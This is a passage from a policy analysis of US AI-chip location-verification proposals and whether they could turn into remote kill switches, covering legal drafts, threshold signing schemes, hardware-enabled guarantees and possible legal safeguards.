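An exporter might be able to comply with the June 2026 amendment through audits, in which case no chip would have to report anything. But exporters would probably prefer software because it costs less. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who compared five kinds of location check. They found that only physical inspections and timed pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result depends on their assumptions, but it suggests that most exporters would choose pings if they could. They may not have that choice, since Rehman reads the House committee's version as leaving it to Commerce.

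Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already sends data from more than 100,000 GPUs to the company's service. A mandate would mainly change who decides what the software reports and who sees the results.

The government's register would be new, and it could name each chip's current user as well as its location. An official who knows the user can write and ask what the chip is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that timed pings protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is fair for the ping itself, which gives only a rough position.

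The amendment would apply existing export-control law's confidentiality rules to all this information, which would largely protect it from public records requests. Chip owners would welcome this, but journalists and researchers would find it harder to learn how officials were using the register.

### What a mandate would change for owners

Nvidia could already add an off switch in an ordinary firmware update, without a location mandate. This is a good objection to the second premise, because it means much of the danger would remain even if Congress dropped the bill.

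A mandate could take away the owner's freedom to refuse updates. Today a data centre that distrusts a new version can stay on the old one for a while. If the location check needed current software, an owner who kept the old version would fail it, and Commerce could require someone to report the failure. The June amendment would also let Commerce require reports of tampering, including "efforts to disable" a security mechanism. An engineer who blocked an update to inspect it first might then look like a smuggler. Commerce could avoid this by writing the rule carefully, and the amendment directs it to allow reasonable time for repairs.

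The idea that location checks could lead to restrictions did not originate with opponents. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that can show where a chip goes and even restrict where someone uses it. IAPS listed as a benefit that location features could "unlock new governance mechanisms" for regulators.

### How a law against smuggling could widen

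Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. The clearest warning sign here is the operating licence for GPUs that Bill Foster, a leading sponsor of the location bill, plans to propose in 2027.

The bill's purposes narrowed over a year of drafting, from the original to the June 2026 version, so it is poor evidence that Congress wants to control everyone's computing. Still, it is broader than some descriptions suggest. CSIS describes it as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, but the kill-switch sentence in the later drafts does not ban them.

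Scher and Thiergart describe how workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, could work like an audit of accounts. The owner logs what each chip did, and an inspector reruns a sample of the logged jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspector then calculates whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden training run. For example, a thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the inspector can confirm 690,000 of them, the remaining 30,000 are too few to hide a job that needed 200,000. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to catch a determined government by simpler signs such as power use.

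Only the May 2025 bill ordered a study of this by name, but the June 2026 amendment's first assessment covers ways to verify whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. Someone in Shenzhen can access a chip in Johor over the internet without moving it, and a timed ping would not detect this. Detecting it would require information about who was logging in or what the chip was computing. The compulsory part of the amendment covers only diversion, so for now detecting remote access is a subject for study.

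The June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department add any country to the list of destinations of concern, and it sets no criteria for doing so. A trade dispute could therefore lead Commerce to apply the diversion rules to a friendly country's chips. The July 2025 draft would have authorised Commerce to extend the controls to chips that foreign companies make with American technology, through a foreign direct product rule. The amendment leaves that out, but Commerce already issues such rules under existing law.

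**Incentives.** The June amendment tells Commerce to develop incentives for companies to adopt any improved mechanisms it identifies. It also asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for countries that accept chips with such mechanisms. The sentence about kill switches covers only what Commerce must require, so it wouldn't stop officials from offering faster licences to a manufacturer that voluntarily added a geofence. A foreign buyer could refuse the geofenced chip and wait longer for one without a geofence. Nobody in government has proposed such an incentive, but it would need less new law than a mandate.

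No version of the bill lets the government order a manufacturer to shut down chips. A president might try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the sanctions on the ICC prosecutor. It lets a president who has declared an emergency block, or "direct and compel", dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The act can clearly make an American company stop serving a customer. It is much less certain that it could make Nvidia write and sign a command that shuts down chips the customer already has.

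Apple faced a similar demand in 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to create something that didn't exist. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so no higher court settled the question. A manufacturer that had already built a shutdown command could not make Apple's objection. Such a command can therefore strengthen the government's legal position, even if the law that required it does not cover emergencies.

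| Way of widening control | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Checking for illegal remote access | In the June 2026 amendment, as part of a study |
| Adding countries of concern | In the June 2026 amendment |
| Incentives for stronger mechanisms | In the June 2026 amendment; using them for geofences is conjecture |
| Workload verification by name | In the May 2025 bill only |
| Any national security or foreign policy purpose | In the 2025 texts, gone by June 2026 |
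| A licence to operate | Foster's announced plan for 2027 |
| An emergency order to shut down chips | Conjecture; in no version of the bill |

The June amendment would make a wider rule harder for companies to challenge in court. It would place the chip rules under a section of export-control law that exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. Courts could still hear claims that Commerce had violated the Constitution or far exceeded its powers, but those claims are harder to win.

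BIS also widened its control in November 2026 without any new statute or chip feature. Its licence rules for Malaysia and four other countries targeted remote access as well as smuggling. Martin quotes BIS as saying that restrictions must not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements". Nvidia promised to implement the rules for GPU servers worldwide and asked Congress to authorise them by statute, which suggests that their legal basis could be firmer. BIS had moved from controlling where chips go towards controlling who uses them before Congress had finished a bill on chip location.

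### The manufacturer in between

The fourth premise assumes that the government can act through the manufacturer. Washington does have influence over Nvidia, an American company that needs export licences. When Jensen Huang lost his job for 11 days in November 2026, President Trump phoned him twice, and Vice President Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report both in *Jensen Huang hearing*, and add that senators talked of subpoenas for board members.

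The government can influence Nvidia, but it is still some way from being able to command it. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House backing, to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defence package. Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to refuse a shutdown order, since every foreign customer would learn of it within hours and start looking for another supplier. The government doesn't hold Nvidia's signing key, so it would need the company's engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a reporter.

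These protections are weaker when the company needs something from the government. A manufacturer awaiting approval for billions of dollars of exports would find it harder to refuse a request, especially if officials asked it to cut off one unpopular customer rather than a whole country. Beijing can put the same kind of pressure on Chinese chipmakers, probably more easily, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Huawei to escape American influence becomes exposed to Chinese influence instead.

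### Capacity, authority and use

To control chips remotely, a government needs three separate things. The first is technical capacity, which requires a mechanism in the chip that somebody can trigger to stop it. The second is legal authority to order this. The third is the practical ability to use the power, which depends on whether the order would reach the chip in time and whether the government could bear the consequences.

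The table applies these tests to four owners, on the assumption that Congress passes a location requirement and nothing stronger.

| Owner | Technical capacity | Legal authority | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company | No documented shutdown code, but the chips are online and take updates | Washington can refuse new chips; the bill orders no shutdown | High, because the company needs more chips |
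| Allied government | The same chips, some of them probably offline | The same, though the ally can protest as a state | Low, because of the diplomatic cost |
| Chinese buyer | The same for lawful chips; smuggled ones may never update | Washington can end sales and restrict support | Low for chips already installed |
| US AI lab | The same chips | None in the bill | Seldom needed, since officials can visit |

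The cloud company has the most to fear. It can't take its chips offline without losing its customers, and it may already have to run Fleet Intelligence. It also needs new chips every year or two to stay competitive. Washington could usually make the company drop a customer by threatening to refuse a licence, without having to disable anything.

An allied government has more ways to resist. It can keep sensitive machines off the internet, offer inspections in place of pings, or make the dispute public. CSIS argues that suspicion alone can cost the seller money, and gives the example of the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland recently reconsidered buying it, partly because they feared US control through its software. CSIS expects chip companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to benefit if American chips get the same reputation. Those companies don't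 yet have much that competes with Nvidia's best products, so an ally might complain but still buy American chips.

In China, the law would make legal buyers easier to control than smugglers, which is almost the reverse of what its supporters would want. A company that bought H200s legally would be the easiest to find and would depend on Nvidia for updates, whereas a smuggler could keep its chips offline and running old firmware.

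### The same chips at home

American labs use the same products that Nvidia exports. Manufacturers save money by making one version, so location software written for chips sent to Malaysia would probably be available on chips in Texas too, even if nobody there had to switch it on.

The bill's requirements cover only chips sent or transferred abroad, so they don't apply to those machines. The June amendment also contains a sentence about chips in the United States, which is in the same list as the one about kill switches and has the same weakness. It provides that nothing directs Commerce to apply the rules at home, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from doing so. Domestic owners are therefore protected more by the limited scope of the main clause than by that sentence.

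A second law could extend the requirement to domestic chips without any change to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart write that many of the mechanisms for checking an international agreement would also suit domestic regulation, which they regard as an advantage. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make American companies report their computing power if they trained very large models or owned very large clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The order did not control how chips operated, but it shows that a president may claim power over domestic computing without a new act of Congress, and its revocation shows that a successor can give up that power just as quickly.

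An American lab would have better protection against a shutdown than a foreign buyer would. It could go to court quickly and demand compensation if the government took its property. It could also lobby the members of Congress considering the rule. The lab's greater risk may be a gradual one, in which officials ask for voluntary reports because the software is already there.

### The powers governments already have

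Governments can stop computing in several ways without any feature in the chip, and some of these are quicker than anything in the bill.

Export licences are the most important. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) notes that companies applying to export advanced AI chips have no presumption of approval, so the Commerce Department can refuse a licence or attach conditions. The CBO doesn't count extra conditions as a new burden on business. Refusing a licence can't stop a chip that a customer has already installed. Control over repairs can come closer, and Congress is considering it for chipmaking machines. According to Faisal, the MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. A similar rule for AI chips would let the government, rather than the company, decide whether to withhold updates.

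Cloud providers offer faster and more precise control. A provider can close one customer's account in minutes and leave everyone else's running, as Microsoft did with a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It also has the customer's payment details and can measure how much computing the customer uses, which a location check would not reveal. CSIS recommends moving enforcement toward cloud providers and compares this to requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. For someone worried about government control over computing, that proposal deserves at least as much attention as timed pings.

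A cruder way for a government to shut down chips is to order the local utility to cut their power. The 10,000 chips in the earlier licensing example would draw about 7 megawatts if they were H100s, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and the utility would know about a customer of that size. Backup generators would only delay the shutdown. Police could also enter the building and seize the machines.

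Governments' existing ways of shutting down computing power work best inside their own territory. Malaysia, for example, can already switch off any data centre within its borders. An off switch in the chip would let the US government do so too, with or without Malaysia's agreement. This new ability would move power from the country that hosts the chips to the country that can give orders to their manufacturer.

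Using a switch would also take fewer people than seizing chips. A handful of people with access to a key can send a signed command, while seizing 10,000 chips takes a court order, a convoy of lorries and dozens of officers, some of whom might object. This difference explains much of the concern about concentrated power, because an order is harder to abuse when many people have to carry it out.

A location check adds far less, giving officials a better idea of where to use the powers they already have. Tavenner's interview describes it as a source of leads for investigators and an added cost for smugglers. US authorities were already getting some leads by hiding trackers in suspicious shipments, a practice that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) criticised. A published rule with timed pings would be less intrusive than these secret trackers,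 provided that it replaced them.

### Would checks replace broader bans?

Supporters of verification argue that it would leave foreign buyers with more computing power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says BIS must currently choose between imposing broad restrictions, which push honest customers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which means accepting more smuggling. If officials could tell which buyers still had their chips, they could approve exports to the honest ones.

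This is plausible, and a Malaysian company would rather have a monitored chip than none. But the June amendment calls only for recommendations and does not oblige Commerce to relax any restrictions. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to lead BIS to refuse more licences. In November, two weeks before Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, BIS added licence requirements for five countries. Those requirements may loosen as tracking spreads, but until then foreign buyers face both the checks and the restrictions.

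### Civilian rules now or security control later

Another argument for acting early is that governments will eventually control computing power, and the choice is who writes the rules. If officials come to see AI as a weapon, they will probably control chips too. A limited law that Congress debated in public, with a civilian department in charge, would then be safer than a system that intelligence and defence agencies improvised in a crisis.

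Recent events give this some support. The November access rule came out four days after Huang's resignation, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before considering public comments. The Chip Security Act would instead have Commerce consult the public and publish a proposed rule before the final one. Scher and Thiergart add that many verification methods need years of research, which is a practical reason to start early. A government that waits for an emergency may have only bans and seizures to choose from.

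One objection is that security agencies could easily take over a civilian system. Congress can put Commerce in charge of the register, but in a crisis other departments would ask for it, and the software would already be tested and compulsory. The June amendment does little to keep them out. Commerce would have to consult the Secretary of Defense on the assessments and requirements, and its reports to Congress could have classified annexes. The amendment also doesn't require any limit on other departments' enforcement powers.

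How much this matters depends on what the agencies would take over. A location system would give them a list of chips and their rough positions, which would help them find data centres but not shut one down, while geofences or operating licences would give them a working off switch. The case for civilian rules now is therefore fairly good for timed pings and much weaker for Foster's planned licence, because officials would be most tempted to use the off switch, and least willing to wait for a court, during a crisis.

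## Which designs and legal limits could keep location checks from becoming an off switch?

A location check is least likely to become an off switch if it has no way to stop the chip and the owner can refuse later updates. Independent landmark servers, published firmware and shared keys each add partial protection. The US texts published so far don't ban kill switches, and for now a foreign buyer has to trust the manufacturer that a chip doesn't have one.

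### Limits on the check itself

A check can show whether a chip is in a region without revealing its position. This is simplest when the chip does the timing itself. If the landmark server does the timing, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could deliberately delay its reply. For example, the Kuala Lumpur chip's 5 ms reply to Singapore places it within 500 km of the landmark there. If the chip waited another 13 ms, the landmark could place it only within 1,800 km. That still rules out China but reveals much less about where the data centre is.

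Yes-or-no answers protect the owner only if the questions are fixed. Someone free to ask about any region could start with Malaysia and keep halving the area. Ten answers would shrink it about a thousandfold if the timing were precise enough. A short, published list of regions would prevent this, though it would not hide the address the owner had already given the Commerce Department.

Independent landmark operators would stop one government from controlling the results of location checks. An operator can make a compliant chip fail by ignoring its pings, which under a geofence would shut the chip down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips send anonymous pings, so that the operator wouldn't know which to ignore, and that they accept landmarks run by several states. Anonymity doesn't help if the operator ignores every anonymous ping. Accepting several states'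 landmarks also carries a risk, because if confirmation from any one landmark is enough, a corrupt operator could give a smuggled chip a false location.

US drafts don't settle who would run the location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) refers to a "trusted, landmark server", but that clause doesn't specify who must trust it. Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor carry out checks, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

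Publishing the firmware's source code would let outsiders search it for a stop command. To check that the manufacturer ships the same code, they would need to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the signed file. Attestation could then show which file a particular chip was running, if the chip's lowest-level code reported it accurately.

An audit of a chip's current firmware can't rule out a kill switch arriving in a later update. In principle, a permanent bottom layer of code could reject any update that contained one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that early versions probably couldn't do this, because engineers would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, and get the permanent layer right the first time. A simpler protection is to let owners decline updates, but then any owner, including a smuggler,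 could also decline security fixes.

If a chip has no disable function, a thief with a stolen key or an official with a borrowed one has nothing to trigger. Keeping the location software on the host computer would help too, but whoever held the manufacturer's firmware key could still change all of the chip's firmware.

If a chip's owner can read a log of who requested its location, when, and what the chip returned, the owner can spot a new requester or a sudden burst of requests. The firmware that responds to the requests may also write the log, so a careful owner would compare it with traffic recorded at the data centre's own router. Logs are also better at showing that something happened than that nothing did. As *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, anyone can show a signature to prove that an update was signed. Proving that nobody signed a secret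 update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

### How shared signing works

If a government did require chips to hold an expiring licence, it could at least share the power to issue one. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip accepts a licence with valid signatures from any three. Even if Washington and one other government refuse to sign, the remaining three can keep the chip running. If a third refuses, the chip stops when its current licence expires.

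With n keyholders and k signatures required, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips. For five keyholders, the options are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Lost keys the scheme can survive | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A low threshold makes a shutdown hard to abuse, but it also lets one or two governments license a chip that everyone else wants stopped. A high threshold prevents that but makes deadlock much more likely. Ordinary failures can also stop the chips. Suppose licences last a week, nobody keeps spares, and each of five keyholders independently fails to sign one week in a hundred. The chips would stop in about five weeks out of a hundred if all five must sign, but only about once in 2,000 years if three signatures are enough.

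In practice, governments' refusals wouldn't be independent, because allies tend to act together. If three of the five governments belonged to one alliance, that alliance could license or stop any chip on its own. Which governments take part therefore matters at least as much as how many must approve a license.

The safe signature threshold also depends on what the keyholders are signing. Owners are better protected when a licence that lets chips run needs few signatures and a new restriction on what chips can do needs many. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) combines a high threshold with a lower one. In its basic scheme, every approving state must sign a change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, which forces owners to update. If the states can't agree on a new version, a smaller group,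 such as a majority, can extend the current one, so no single state can shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign.

Under that scheme, a group large enough to extend the old rules could publicly agree to a stricter version, then secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for some approvers to extort the others by refusing to sign. If two of three approvers must sign, any two could threaten to let the chips lock unless the third met their demands.

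Aarne and Petrie also expect major powers to insist on a veto over new rules. Without one, the other members could agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, as in the top row of the table. That would protect owners well but be nearly useless for export control, since China could license smuggled chips.

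### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed the most detailed proposal for chips that rival governments could all trust. They wrote it for ARIA, a British government research agency, with future agreements on dangerous AI in mind. The design relies on a guarantee processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip it monitors. This processor can sign a narrow claim, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data.

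If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit can destroy the AI chip. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and use it as a kill switch. They also want the whole design to be open source so that each government can examine it.

The control outsiders get depends on how the chip is configured. In the mildest version, the processor only produces proofs, and the owner decides whether to send them. An owner could also accept a binding rule that they can't cancel for a fixed period. In stronger versions, the processor blocks forbidden work, or blocks all work without a current licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a licence for general use as "effectively a remote off-switch".

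The paper acknowledges that a worldwide system like this could be badly abused, but argues that the proof-only version would give governments no new coercive power. That is true of the hardware. A government could still pass a law punishing owners who withhold proofs, but it would have to enforce that law through its courts and police, and the chips would keep running in the meantime.

One proposal for the stronger versions is a "baseline ruleset", which its proponents compare to a bill of rights. Even without a licence, a chip could always do approved work, such as running a model the authorities had already judged safe, or any work in a small cluster with slow links to the outside. A shutdown would then stop large training runs but not a hospital's diagnostic software. The baseline protects owners only if nobody can remove it later, which also means that nobody could reliably fix a mistake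 in it.

Dalrymple's original idea would have protected privacy much better, because chips would have enforced the rules by themselves and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. The four authors concluded that this was probably out of reach for early versions. Nobody could trust a new enclosure enough to do without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations. The proposal therefore needs much the same register that critics of the Chip Security Act dislike.

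### Buterin's all-or-nothing switch

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts an off switch but wants one that can't be used against a particular owner. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, he proposed that industrial AI hardware contain a trusted chip that needs weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any signature were missing, all the hardware would stop.

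Each signature would be valid on every device, so the bodies couldn't keep an American data centre running without also keeping a Chinese one running. An ordinary licence, by contrast, names one chip, so the issuer can renew it for a friend and withhold it from an enemy. The bodies might still try to pass the signatures privately to a favoured user. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could be designed to require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can copy.

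This makes selective punishment much harder, because a government that wanted to shut down a rival's chips would also have to shut down those of its own companies and probably its army. Buterin sees the military's inclusion as a major advantage, because he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them.

He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would accept the same signature as one in Texas, so the scheme couldn't enforce export controls or replace location checks.

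The proposal has several problems:

- Any one of the three bodies could stop everything, whether through a dispute, a cyberattack or a lost key. A three-of-five rule would reduce this risk, though three bodies would then be able to overrule two that wanted a pause.
- The cost of a shutdown would not fall equally. A country with many older chips, or factories that could make chips without the lock, would lose less than its rivals. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger in their own scheme, where a state that had secretly unlocked its chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.
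- A later firmware update could add a check for individual chips, which would turn the general switch into a selective one. The rule that signatures work everywhere would have to be somewhere that updates can't reach.
- A total shutdown is too drastic for most emergencies. It would stop weather forecasts and medical research along with the dangerous project, so the bodies might hesitate even when they should act.

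Buterin describes the idea as a stopgap because he expects that work needing a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He would turn to it only if making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes proved too weak. He thinks the inconvenience of fetching a signature every week would help by discouraging anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

### What the law could add

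Technical safeguards need legal ones, because a government that can order the manufacturer to change the firmware can also order it to remove the technical safeguards. The June 2026 amendment, the latest published version of the Chip Security Act, contains few legal safeguards.

| Safeguard | In the June 2026 amendment? |
|---|---|
| Ban on disabling features | No; nothing directs Commerce to require them, but nothing forbids it |
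| Limits on who may see location records | Partly; confidentiality rules keep most records from the public, with little to restrict other agencies |
| Court review | Yes, but narrower than for most federal rules |
| Expiry date | Apparently none for the diversion check |
| Public reporting | Partly; Commerce reports to Congress, and the reports may have classified annexes |

Some of the bill's supporters overstate its protection against kill switches. CAIS Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the sentence it quotes as evidence provides only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" them. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) similarly says that the rule of construction in the March 2026 version "ensures" that required mechanisms don't affect how chips function. Any supporters who believe the bill already bans kill switches should have little objection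 to adding an explicit ban.

An effective ban would have to cover Commerce's other powers, especially its power to attach conditions to export licences. Otherwise, officials could require through an export licence what they couldn't require through the Act. The ban should also describe the prohibited effect and not just name a "kill switch", since an expiring operating licence or an adjustable limit on links can have the same effect. It should apply only to features that someone other than the owner controls, so that chips can still slow themselves down when they overheat.

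Under a ban on government mandates, manufacturers could still choose to build a switch. Congress could forbid exporters from including one without the buyer's written consent, though a buyer with no other supplier might have to agree. A later Congress could repeal any of these rules, but it would have to do so openly, which would give owners some warning.

Limits on location records matter most in a crisis, when other agencies would want access to the data. A strong rule would let officials use the data to investigate chip diversion, require a court order for any other use, and set a deadline for deleting old records.

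Court review works fairly well for a disputed location check, because the chip keeps running during the dispute. It works badly for expiring licences, because a company with 30-day licences could lose all its computing before a judge had reviewed the case. A law that allowed such licences should therefore also keep them renewing until the court had ruled. Congress could also give a court one of the signing keys for any new restriction.

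With an expiry date, Congress would have to vote again to keep the checks. Without one, opponents have to win a vote for repeal. The amendment sets an end date for its yearly assessments but not for the checks themselves. The software would still be on the chips after the requirement expired, so the law should also let owners remove it.

Public reports could show how many checks Commerce received, how many compliant chips failed them, and how often other agencies asked for records, without revealing the location of any data centre. The public consultation in the June amendment would let outsiders comment on the rules before they took effect, but not see how officials used the system afterwards.

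### Could a foreign buyer check for itself?

A bank in Malaysia that buys AI chips can run some checks for an off switch without anyone's permission. It can isolate a server and watch what the chip tries to send, as Ruter did with its buses, and it can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring agent. Neither check would find a command that stays dormant until it receives a particular signal. To rule that out, the bank would need the firmware's source code, the chip's design, and evidence that the chip in its rack matches both.

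Even a published design may contain a hidden, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that engineers from rival countries review the design together and make one another justify every choice, because it is harder to justify a deliberate weakness than to hide one.

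Checking that real chips match the design means destroying some of them. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take about one finished device in a thousand at random, test it, and photograph the circuits of at least some of the sample in great detail. If p is the share of devices they take and n the number of altered ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

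If each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one device from a saboteur who had altered 1,000. If the saboteur had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't send the altered ones to a chosen country.

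If Nvidia had put a switch in every chip, sampling would be less of an obstacle, because any chip an inspector examined would contain it. The switch would still be hard to recognise, because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors and an inspector without the manufacturer's design would have little idea which ones belonged there.

Another approach would guard against backdoors by letting each side trust its own hardware. Two rival blocs would each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. In one version, the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly cheat, and Aarne and Petrie hope the extra cost would be modest, perhaps rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so each would have a new kill switch.

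Most of these designs have not been built. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees as "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a working version would take an outside research project costing $10 million to $100 million. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering might be ready in one to three years, and an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. Data centres could have the parts in two to four years if they fitted easily into existing servers. Otherwise, data centres would have to wait for chipmakers to build them in.

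Designers can start from existing open-source security processors such as OpenTitan, but securing the enclosure is a more serious problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that national governments can probably break into the best enclosures available today, though nobody has a good estimate of the cost per device. This weakness matters much more between two governments that each suspect the other of cheating than for a bank that only wants to know what its own chips contain, because the bank has no reason to attack them.

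Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. If Commerce allows that substitution, a buyer can keep its chips off the internet and have an auditor count them in person. It can also delay each firmware update until its engineers have tested it. The buyer still wouldn't know everything in the firmware, but it would be much harder for an outsider to send a command to the chips. These precautions would not protect the buyer against a licence that expires.
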